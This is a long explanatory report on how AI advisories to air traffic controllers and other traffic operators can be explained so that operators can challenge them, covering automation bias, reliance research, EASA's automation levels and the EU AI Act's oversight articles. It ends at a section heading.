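# Explaining AI recommendations to air traffic controllers and other traffic operators who must be able to challenge or override them

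## What an AI advisory is and what a controller does with it

Air traffic controllers, train dispatchers, motorway control-room staff and vessel traffic officers all direct traffic. Software has long helped them monitor that traffic. Newer software, much of it built with artificial intelligence (AI), also proposes actions, such as turning an aircraft, holding a train or opening a lane. Such a proposal is called an advisory. The person who receives it may accept, change or reject it, and remains responsible for the result in every case. In this report, "operator" means anyone who directs traffic from a control room, and "controller" means an operator who handles aircraft.

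Advisories differ in how much time people have to consider them. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended a planning system named SMART to all 22 of its en route centres in November 2026. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide. Several people can therefore object before a flight changes its route. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. In contrast to SMART's recommendations, an advisory that two aircraft are about to come too close goes to one controller, who has a few minutes at best and is also busy with other aircraft.

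### One conflict from start to finish

Two aircraft are in conflict when they are predicted to come closer together than the required minimum distance. For example, two airliners are at the same level, each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft A is flying east and is 40 miles from the point where their tracks cross. Aircraft B is flying north and is 42 miles from it. The aircraft are 58 miles apart, and an untrained observer would see nothing wrong on the radar display.

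In 5.1 minutes, each aircraft will have flown 41 miles. A will then be one mile past the crossing point and B one mile short of it, which puts them √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 miles apart. That time and distance describe their closest point of approach. The rules require them to stay 5 miles apart, and they will break that limit about 4.7 minutes from now.

The controller first has to detect the conflict, either by mentally projecting both tracks forward or with the help of an alert, and then choose a solution. Either aircraft could turn, climb or descend; a change of speed is usually too slow to help at this range. Since A will reach the crossing first, one natural answer is to send B behind it by turning B left, towards the side A has come from. The controller also has to consider what else may limit the choice, such as a third aircraft to the west, a storm, a closed military area, or a neighbouring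 sector that expects B at a certain point. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, stresses the tacit knowledge that controllers bring to such work, and argues for taking it into account as AI enters conflict detection and resolution.

After choosing, the controller gives the instruction by radio and listens as the pilot reads it back, because a misheard number can undo a good plan. The controller then watches B's track turn, checks that the gap is widening as expected, and later sends B back to its route.

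Automation can take over any part of this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a scheme from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues that divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Detecting a conflict falls under the first two, choosing a turn under the third and making the radio call under the fourth. Tools have tended to automate these functions in that order. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes the aids at its Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace over part of north-western Europe, as limited to detecting conflicts. The planned successor, ARGOS, is to show the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. According to mombergerairport.info, Maastricht introduced an intermediate tool, LORD, in March 2024. It draws safe and unsafe actions on the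 display and leaves the choice to the controller.

An advisory goes one step beyond such a drawing, because it picks. In the running example the system displays "turn B left 10 degrees".

### Where the reasons go when a model learns

An older, rule-based tool could produce that advice by following a programmer's instructions. It might project both tracks, find that the aircraft would come within 5 miles of each other, and try turns in a fixed order until one gives enough room. Anyone who wants to know why it proposed a left turn can trace the steps to the rule that applied.

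Machine learning, by contrast, uses algorithms that get better with exposure to data, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which list conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in aviation. A developer might give a model many thousands of past conflicts, together with what controllers did about each. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs are close to those past decisions. Alternatively, the developer might use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in a simulator and is rewarded for keeping aircraft apart. Both methods produce a mathematical function that takes positions, speeds and headings and calculates a score for each possible turn. The system advises "left 10 degrees" when that turn has the highest score.

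No single parameter in a large neural network stands for "pass behind A" or "avoid the storm", so an engineer can inspect every parameter without finding the reason for the turn. Worse, the model may have learned a habit without learning the reason for it. Suppose controllers in this sector used to turn northbound traffic left because a military area to the east was often active. A model trained on their decisions could keep favouring left turns after the area closed permanently, and its advice would look ordinary. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, warns that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, and that developers may be unable to describe their behaviour fully in written requirements, as they would for conventional software.

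The distinction between the two kinds of software is less sharp than this suggests. A small decision tree is a learned model, yet a patient reader can trace one of its branches from top to bottom. A program that applies explicit rules to a hundred thousand candidate routes is readable in principle, but nobody could follow it in a control room.

### Transparency and explainability

Transparency and explainability are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency is how far a system shows its inner workings, whether or not the user understands them. Explainability concerns whether the user can understand why the system produced this output and not another. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each without the other ("ATCO" is short for air traffic controller). A conflict detector that reveals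 its neural network's algorithm is transparent, but it isn't explainable if the algorithm is too complex for a controller to understand. A detector that displays "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" gives a usable explanation even if its maker keeps the internal logic secret.

In the second case, the displayed sentence may describe the traffic correctly but have little to do with what produced the output. An explanation's validity is whether it reflects what produced the output, and a controller cannot judge that from the wording.

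Which property matters more depends on who needs the information. Engineers, auditors and accident investigators need detail about how the model works, which EASA calls development explainability, and can spend weeks studying it. The controller needs operational explainability, which means understandable, relevant, valid and timely information on how the system reached its output. Some objections to AI in aviation are mainly about development explainability. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decision-making. A manufacturer could meet that demand with complete documentation and still give the controller a screen that shows only "B left 10".

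An advisory on such a screen is a black-box recommendation, meaning that it comes without usable information on why the system made it. The term describes what the operator receives, so even a simple, fully documented rule can produce a black-box recommendation. A neural network's advisory need not be one if the display gives the controller usable information on the reasons for it.

### Relying too much and too little

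Four terms describe what goes wrong between an operator and a tool.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice or alerts instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a controller to turn aircraft B left as advised without looking for a third aircraft, or to overlook a conflict because no alert appeared.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of automation that has usually been right. It can set in long before a piece of advice is wrong, which makes it hard for controllers to notice in themselves.

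Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance is also harmful, because the controller does all the work unaided and may end up with a poorer solution. EASA defines over-reliance more broadly, as a state in which the user is "excessively relying on, depending on or trusting in" the system. The narrower definition, accepting wrong advice, is more useful for testing because an evaluator can count the wrong advisories that controllers accepted but cannot count excessive trust. Experiments are needed to determine how often, and under what conditions, operators accept wrong advice.

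### Who decides: EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority the human end user keeps, where authority means the ability to decide without anyone else's approval. Its 2024 concept paper, which prepares for later rules, defines three levels with two sublevels each. The table also shows what each would mean for aircraft A and B.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the end user | In the running example |
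|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full | It highlights A and B and shows 1.4 miles in 5.1 minutes |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the decision | Full | It proposes "turn B left 10 degrees"; the controller decides and gives the instruction |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides or acts under the user's direction | Full | It sends the turn to B by data link; the controller can check and stop every such step |
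| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | It resolves this conflict while the controller handles another, and the two can swap tasks |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it for safety | Limited, upon alerting | It separates all traffic and calls the controller when an alert goes off |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | No controller takes part |

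The 2026 wording adds a Level 0 below these. In its paper on AI in aviation, EASA describes Level 0 as automatically gathering and analysing information without direct contact with an end user or any link to decision-making. A model that sorts recorded radar tracks for later study would probably belong there.

The advisory in the running example is Level 1B, but a small change in the interface can change its level. If the controller clicks "accept" and the system itself transmits the turn, the classification is unclear. One passage in the 2024 text places automatic execution of a human decision at Level 2A, while a note allows some automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. EASA advises applicants in doubt to assume the higher level. The level is fixed and reflects the most that a system can do, even if it seldom does it, so a learned system that proposed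 turns by day and carried them out alone at night would keep its night-time level during the day. The 2024 scheme applies only to systems that contain a machine-learning model. A rule-based tool that gives identical advice has no AI level, although the controller faces the same decision.

The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. A proposed new issue adds Level 3, the top of the scale, along with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit logic or stored knowledge. EASA (2026), in *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*, invited comments on it until 12 August. The need for explanation grows with the level, but it already exists at Level 1B, where the controller formally has full authority and may have little time to use it. EASA acknowledges that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

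### Judging an answer faster than finding one

Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* contrasts two routes to automation, one in which tools speed up human decisions and one in which machines make most of the decisions and operators monitor them. Designers usually intend advisories to speed up human decisions, but an advisory does this only if the controller can judge it faster than they could have worked out the answer alone.

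An advisory saves time only if the controller can check it quickly enough. Suppose a controller needs *s* seconds to solve a conflict unaided and *c* seconds to check an advisory. Accepting an advisory takes *c* seconds, and rejecting one takes *c* + *s*, because the controller must then solve the conflict anyway. If the controller rejects a share *p* of all advisories, the average time is *c* + *ps*, which is less than *s* only if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*s*. A controller who would need 20 seconds unaided and rejects one advisory in ten therefore has less than 18 seconds to notice the advisory, read it and any explanation, and look at the surrounding traffic. The quickest way to meet that limit is to stop checking, and on a day when all the advice is right, a controller who accepts everything unread will look the most efficient.

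Delay also makes the advice out of date. The 10-degree turn keeps A and B 5 miles apart only if B starts it within about a minute and a half. After that, B needs a sharper turn.

Some of the checking is easy. A display can show at a glance whether the turn gives A enough room, no matter what kind of model proposed it, because that depends only on geometry. Factors outside the pair are harder to check. If the model never received the position of the storm, the controller needs to know that, and projecting the two tracks will not reveal it.

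How long a controller takes to assess an advisory also depends on the plan they already had in mind. If they planned to turn aircraft B left, recognising the same plan on the screen takes only a moment. The closeness of an advisory to the operator's own solution is called strategic conformance. Fennedy and colleagues presented eight licensed controllers with an imaginary advisory that turned one aircraft and changed the altitude of another. In one of the situations they posed, the controller disagreed, believing that a direct turn would be enough. A controller in that position has to compare two solutions with no obvious reason for the difference. The system may have accounted for something the controller missed, or it may be wrong, and finding out which can take longer than solving the conflict from scratch.

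An advisory can be useful even when it saves no time, if it identifies a conflict the controller overlooked or a better way to resolve one. But in those cases the controller has no answer of their own to compare with the advisory.

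## How operators come to accept wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing something because the system did not flag it.

Suppose a third aircraft, C, is flying north alongside aircraft B, 10 miles to its west and at the same level, and the model never received C's position. Turning B left 10 degrees would still resolve the conflict with aircraft A, but it would bring B within 5 miles of C in less than four minutes. A controller who gives that instruction without checking for traffic to the west makes an error of commission.

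An error of omission can occur when a tool gives no advisory. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two operations rooms and report in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* that conflict detection tools in UK upper airspace work from the clearances controllers have issued. If a pilot climbed past the assigned level, a tool that used only clearances would show no conflict, and a controller used to waiting for alerts might not notice the climb.

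An explanation attached to an advisory might help the controller notice that a recommended turn is wrong, but it cannot help with a conflict the system never detected, because there is no output to explain. Most of the classic experiments with controllers tested detection aids, so they provide more evidence about errors of omission, in which the controller misses a problem the system failed to flag. Advisories add the risk of errors of commission, in which the controller follows wrong advice. The better evidence on these errors comes from outside air traffic control.

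### Why people stop checking

If a system gives a controller 50 advisories a shift and one in a thousand is wrong, a wrong one appears on average once every 20 shifts. A controller who checks every advisory will rarely find an error, and each check takes time away from pilots' calls, neighbouring sectors and other aircraft. The controller gradually shifts attention to where it seems to do more good, which is not unreasonable given the system's record.

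Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and explained them largely by where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An operator with only one screen to watch may monitor it well, so a demonstration with a light workload may not reveal the problem. The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

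Operators can accept wrong advice even after looking at information that contradicts it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments on a supervisory control task, in which people oversee an automated process and deal with its faults. Participants followed wrong advice, an error of commission, for three reasons. Some did not check all the relevant information. Others checked it, saw that it contradicted the aid and discounted it. A third group looked at the contradictory information without taking it in. A display that puts aircraft C in front of the controller deals with the first problem but may not solve the other two.

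The same experiments showed that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a stretch of correct operation did. People lost trust faster than they gained it. A controller's behaviour just after a bad advisory is therefore a poor guide to their behaviour six months later, and vice versa.

Sharing responsibility can also make operators less likely to check advice. Many control positions have two people, one talking to the aircraft and one planning, and each may assume that the other person or the system has checked. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so a second person won't necessarily catch wrong advice. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.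 But controllers already answer for every instruction they give, so they probably have most of this benefit.

### What controllers did when the aid failed

The most relevant experiments are more than 20 years old. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced, fully qualified controllers a conflict detection aid in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes and controllers watch for problems. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and reported less mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

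The controllers were capable of finding the conflict, since they found it more often without help. However, the result rests on a single conflict, and a different one might have stood out more on the display.

Rovira and Parasuraman followed this up in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (2010), in which 12 fully qualified controllers each worked four 30-minute scenarios. Some of the simulated aircraft manoeuvred freely and the controllers handled the rest. Reliable automation again made conflict detection faster and more accurate. Controllers detected only 25% of the conflicts on which the aid failed when it was prone to misses, and 50% when it was prone to false alarms. These rates are alarming, but with only 12 controllers, a few detections either way would change them a lot. Rovira and Parasuraman's related conference paper, *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air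 Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (2007), described the difference between the two types of failure as only a marginal trend, though the drop in performance with an imperfect aid was significant.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people coped less well when the automation failed and had a poorer grasp of the situation. These problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. An advisory is just past that point because it recommends an action. EASA classifies this as a move from Level 1A to Level 1B, which formally leaves the controller's authority unchanged.

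Based on the same research, slides from NASA suggest that transparency might repair people's response to failures without giving up the benefits of automation, though they also raise the question of whether this would be a "free lunch".

### How good an aid has to be

In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of 12 studies for the FAA. They estimated that a tool improves performance once it is right more than about 65% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so 65% is too uncertain to use as a requirement in a specification.

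A little algebra shows why such a crossover exists and what it hides. Let *r* be the share of conflicts that the aid flags. Controllers detect a share *a* of the flagged conflicts, a share *b* of those the aid misses, and a share *m* when they have no aid at all. The aid helps on average if

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* > *m*, or equivalently *r* > (*m* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

Suppose controllers catch 80% of conflicts unaided, 95% of those the aid flags and 25% of those it misses. Only the last figure relates to an experiment, and real controllers miss far fewer conflicts than the other two imply. With these figures, the aid has to flag more than about 79% of conflicts before controllers catch more with it than without it. If it flags 99%, controllers miss about 57 conflicts in every 1,000, compared with 200 unaided. But they miss seven or eight of the ten conflicts that the aid fails to flag, compared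 with two if they had no aid.

People who argue about automation bias often have only one of these two facts in mind. A manager who counts all losses of separation will want the tool, but an investigator looking at the one that happened will find a controller who would probably have seen it without the tool. The formula also leaves out a likely feedback, in which *b* falls as *r* rises because a better aid gives people less reason to look for themselves.

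The 65% figure is also conditional, because Rein and colleagues were building on a meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon that included only studies where users could see all the raw data and knew that the aid was imperfect. A study of black-box recommendations based on data the controller can't see would not have qualified.

### False alerts and the missing cry-wolf effect

So far the danger has been too much trust. Alerts in live facilities might be expected to cause too little, because so many of them are false. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in US en route facilities were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low. It based these estimates on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air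 traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from a system covering West African upper airspace and judged 313 to be false.

Even a well-built detector can produce rates like these, because conflicts are so rare that a small error rate on harmless traffic can generate as many false alerts as true ones. For example, if 10 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, a detector that flags 95% of the conflicts and 1% of the harmless pairs will produce about 9.5 true alerts and 9.9 false ones. About half its alerts are false, even though it classifies about 99% of the pairs correctly.

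This also makes "accuracy" ambiguous in a supplier's brochure. If we ignore the harmless pairs that the detector correctly did not flag, its score drops from 99% to 48%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the FAA's conflict probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The probe scored above the whole confidence interval for a useful aid when they counted a generous number of harmless pairs, and below it when they counted none.

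*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found that controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. Losses of separation were no more common at those facilities either. Wickens and colleagues used radar data from live traffic at five facilities. For each of 497 conflict alerts, they recorded whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false.

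The reason seems to be that controllers had often found the conflict themselves and acted before the alert appeared. A false alert does little damage to someone who has been watching the two aircraft and can see why it went off.

I would be careful about carrying this good news over to advisories.

The controllers in that study resisted false alerts because they were still detecting conflicts themselves. If a system takes over detection and just proposes a turn, the controller loses the independent knowledge that made false alerts harmless.

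### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, partly because rejecting a good turn usually has no visible effect, while accepting a bad one may lead to an incident and an investigation. In the worst case, though, the system had found a conflict that the controller missed, and rejecting its advice has the same result as accepting bad advice.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, separates two responses that designers often treat as a single thing called trust. Compliance is acting when a warning appears, and reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is carrying on as normal when no warning appears. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed hazards mainly reduce reliance. A controller can therefore end up in the dangerous position of dismissing most of a tool's alerts while still depending on it to catch every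 hazard.

People can also give up on a tool too early. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found something similar in controllers, who felt more confident about working without automation after using an imperfect aid than after using a reliable one.

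Sometimes a whole organisation relies too little on a tool. Rein and colleagues reported that controllers generally thought the FAA's conflict probe gave too many false alerts. At the time, its warnings appeared only on the secondary display, which a controller working alone in heavy traffic hardly looked at. There was a legitimate concern that moving the warnings to the radar display would distract controllers, but leaving them on the secondary display meant that the controllers with the least spare capacity benefited least from a tool that could warn them 20 minutes ahead.

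Cases of under-reliance are not equally serious, which complicates counting them. A controller who rejects "turn B left" and climbs aircraft B instead may have solved the conflict just as well. This is still under-reliance by the definition used here, but it matters much less than rejecting the only safe option.

### When explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice

In one study, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested the usual argument for explanations, which is that people who can see the reasons will accept good advice and reject bad advice. Online workers judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their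 results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement over showing the AI's answer and its confidence.

An overall score can conceal an increase in the acceptance of wrong advice. Suppose 950 of 1,000 advisories are right and 50 are wrong, and an explanation raises acceptance of both kinds by 10 percentage points. Operators then accept 95 more right advisories and 5 more wrong ones. A trial that measured only the total number of correct decisions would show a gain of 90. Whether that is a success depends on what happens to the aircraft in the five cases where operators accepted wrong advice.

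Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that whether explanations reduce over-reliance depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. In their account, people decide whether to check by weighing the effort of working through the task or the explanation against the ease of accepting the answer. In five studies with 731 participants, people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. An explanation that made the proposed route easy to verify reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones, where people could check the answer without it. The benefit also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow. People relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

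Roughly, an advisory is worth checking if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss from accepting it, exceeds the time and effort of the check. If one advisory in a thousand is wrong and a check takes five seconds, the loss has to be equivalent to more than 5,000 seconds of the controller's time, or about 83 minutes. A collision is worse than that, so the organisation should want every advisory checked. The controller, however, spends the five seconds every time and almost never sees the loss. Cutting the check to one second reduces that imbalance, but urging controllers to be vigilant does not.

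Newer evidence supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. The extra effort was in correcting the error rather than finding it, but a controller who rejects an advisory has to do both.

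The idea that explanations help when they make advice easier to check seems broadly right. It explains why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from highlighting the words behind an AI's verdict on a review, since people still had to read the review. But it assumes that the explanation lets the operator check the advice against something independent. In the example with aircraft C, an honest explanation might be "passes 6 miles behind A, no other traffic affected". This is quick to read and consistent with the advice, but both came from the same incomplete data, and only the radar display shows C.

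A language model can write an equally confident paragraph for a right answer and a wrong one, so readers can't tell which they have from the quality of the prose. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 online workers checked factual claims using either a model's explanations or passages from a search. Workers with the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they followed the explanations too readily when these were wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance but did not work significantly better than the search passages.

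Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, similarly found in an experiment with 308 participants that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both can help the reader notice a mistake. Designers can hardly plan for contradictions, but the finding suggests that smoothing out a clumsy explanation may remove the only clue that something is wrong.

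### From online workers to licensed controllers

People paid a few cents to judge beer reviews differ from controllers in training, motivation and stakes. Medical evidence suggests that expertise gives some protection against accepting wrong advice, but not enough.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced group rated 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced group 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%, so even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right.

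Explanations did not protect professionals from wrong advice either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases, where their unaided accuracy was 73%. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When images showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a study that also linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions. The researchers argue that good AI performance and brief training are not enough, and that evaluators should test how people perform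 with good, mediocre and poor AI output.

Controllers have some defences that these participants lacked. Procter and Rouncefield found that UK controllers adjust how much they trust each tool. They learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases need a second look, compare tools with one another, and draw on their understanding of how each tool works. They are trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision. *Trustworthy AI*, an earlier UK study, describes this trust as having "contours", meaning that a user trusts the same tool more in some regions than in others.

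*Trustworthy AI* (2025), which covered tools such as decision support for conflict detection, argues that knowing how controllers judge these tools will matter for designing their successors.

A learned advisory system weakens several of these defences. Controllers can pass on a tip such as "don't trust it when someone is climbing through a level" only if the tool keeps failing in the same recognisable way. A neural network may fail on combinations of circumstances too complicated to describe in a sentence, and a retrained version may fail on different ones. Comparing tools works only if they don't share faulty data. Controllers' skills can also fade. UK controllers must work at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a sector, and Procter and Rouncefield cite warnings from several studies that purely supervisory work could erode the skills those hours are meant to preserve.

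All the controller experiments on failing aids described above used conventional automation, with failures arranged by the experimenters. Recent studies of learned or agent-based systems have mostly examined other things. Unmanned Airspace describes a trial at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, in which eight licensed controllers with more than ten years' experience worked with and without an AI advisory trained on real controllers' decisions. The account gives no count of wrong advisories accepted. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers observe two types of agent in simulated exercises. They studied what the controllers' trust depended on, not whether the controllers would have stopped a bad instruction.

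Nobody seems to have repeated the 2005 experiment with a machine-learning system that proposes turns. A designer estimating errors of omission can start from Rovira and Parasuraman's figures of 25% and 50%, though they come from a small sample. There is no comparable figure for errors of commission by licensed controllers following a machine-learning system's advice, and using one from radiology would be a guess.

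## Find out which rules apply and what they ask for

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is a good starting point for anyone specifying a traffic advisory system in Europe because it explicitly mentions automation bias. Its requirements on explanation and human oversight do not yet apply to any traffic system. From December 2027 they will apply directly to some road traffic systems, but they will apply to air and rail traffic only through those sectors' own laws.

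The Act puts most duties on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a motorway control room, the provider is usually a software supplier and the deployer is the authority or company that runs the room. An organisation that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

### What Articles 13 and 14 ask for

Both articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

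Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. "Where applicable" weakens the last requirement considerably, because the provider must describe any explanation function that exists but is not clearly required to include one. The instructions are also meant for the deployer, which is an organisation, so a long manual could satisfy much of Article 13 even if the operator's screen shows no reasons.

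Article 14 deals more directly with operators. Under the current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

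Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on that list, since neither expertise nor seeing contradictory information reliably stops people from following wrong advice. A warning on the login screen might satisfy the wording on automation bias without changing how operators behave. The article's opening paragraph requires more. The system must be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. If operators in a trial accept most of the wrong advisories, the provider will struggle to show that their oversight is effective.

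The article sets no time limit for a human decision. The power to "reverse" a decision is also more limited in traffic than in an office. A bank clerk can reverse a loan refusal, but once aircraft B has flown a turn, the controller can only give another instruction.

Providers may build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as training or extra staff. Before signing the contract, a purchaser should ask which measures the deployer must carry out, since the price may not include their cost.

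### Which control rooms the Act reaches

A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists uses, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Annex I lists product laws, and those in its Section B, including the laws on rail and marine equipment, keep their own approval procedures. Nearly all of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, does not apply directly to high-risk systems under Section B. Instead, the Act amends the sector laws, and Mishcon de Reya's *Chapter 13 Final Provisions* lists the amending articles.

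| Control room | Route | Effect of Articles 13 and 14 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Annex III, critical infrastructure | Direct, if the system meets the conditions below | 2 December 2027 |
| Air | Article 108, amending Regulation 2018/1139 | The Commission must take them into account when it makes aviation rules | Duty on the Commission since 27 July 2026; no date for the resulting rules |
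| Rail | Article 106, amending Directive 2016/797 | The same, for rail rules | As for air |
| Vessel | Article 105, amending Directive 2014/90/EU | The same, for marine equipment rules | As for air |

The directive in the vessel row, 2014/90/EU, covers equipment carried aboard ships, so it probably does not apply to software in a traffic centre on shore. An advisory system bought by a vessel traffic service may therefore fall under neither annex.

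A tool can come under the Act without using machine learning. The amended text's list of AI types for conformity assessment bodies includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. A planner that searches thousands of candidate train sequences could therefore be an AI system under the Act, even though it has no AI level under EASA's 2024 classification.

### When a road traffic advisory is high-risk

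A supplier might sell a motorway monitoring system as a way to reduce congestion. The system advises the operator when to open the hard shoulder to traffic. If it fails to detect a broken-down car there and the operator accepts its advice to open the hard shoulder, vehicles could drive towards the car at speed.

Whether this system is high-risk depends first on whether it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The regulation excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance and performance optimisation, but the exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety.

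The supplier would probably argue that the system is meant to ease congestion and that the operator is supposed to look at the cameras before opening the lane. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page partly support the supplier. In those examples, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, while an analytics platform that does not directly trigger safety-relevant changes is not. The hard-shoulder system falls between the two because it proposes a change that a person then triggers.

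The page's electricity examples are more like advisory tools, but they are hard to reconcile with each other. A tool that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not classed as high-risk, partly because it only adds to the operator's options. But a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown is classed as high-risk.

Article 14 counts against the supplier's position because it singles out systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers as a particular concern for automation bias. That would make little sense if a human decision were always enough to take a system out of the high-risk class. It therefore seems safer to treat an advisory system as a safety component whenever accepting a wrong advisory could injure someone. If that turns out to be too cautious, the result is some unnecessary documentation. Wrongly leaving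 the system out of the high-risk class could mean redesigning the interface after operators have learned to use it.

A safety component is high-risk only if its deployer is also a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft. The same software can therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another. Deployers need not tell suppliers whether they have this status, and may just require high-risk compliance in their procurement documents. A supplier who hopes to sell to more than one road authority will probably have to design the software to meet the high-risk requirements.

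All these examples are provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, seven weeks before the EU's legislators signed the new definition of a safety component into law.

### The dates, and what happens to systems already in use

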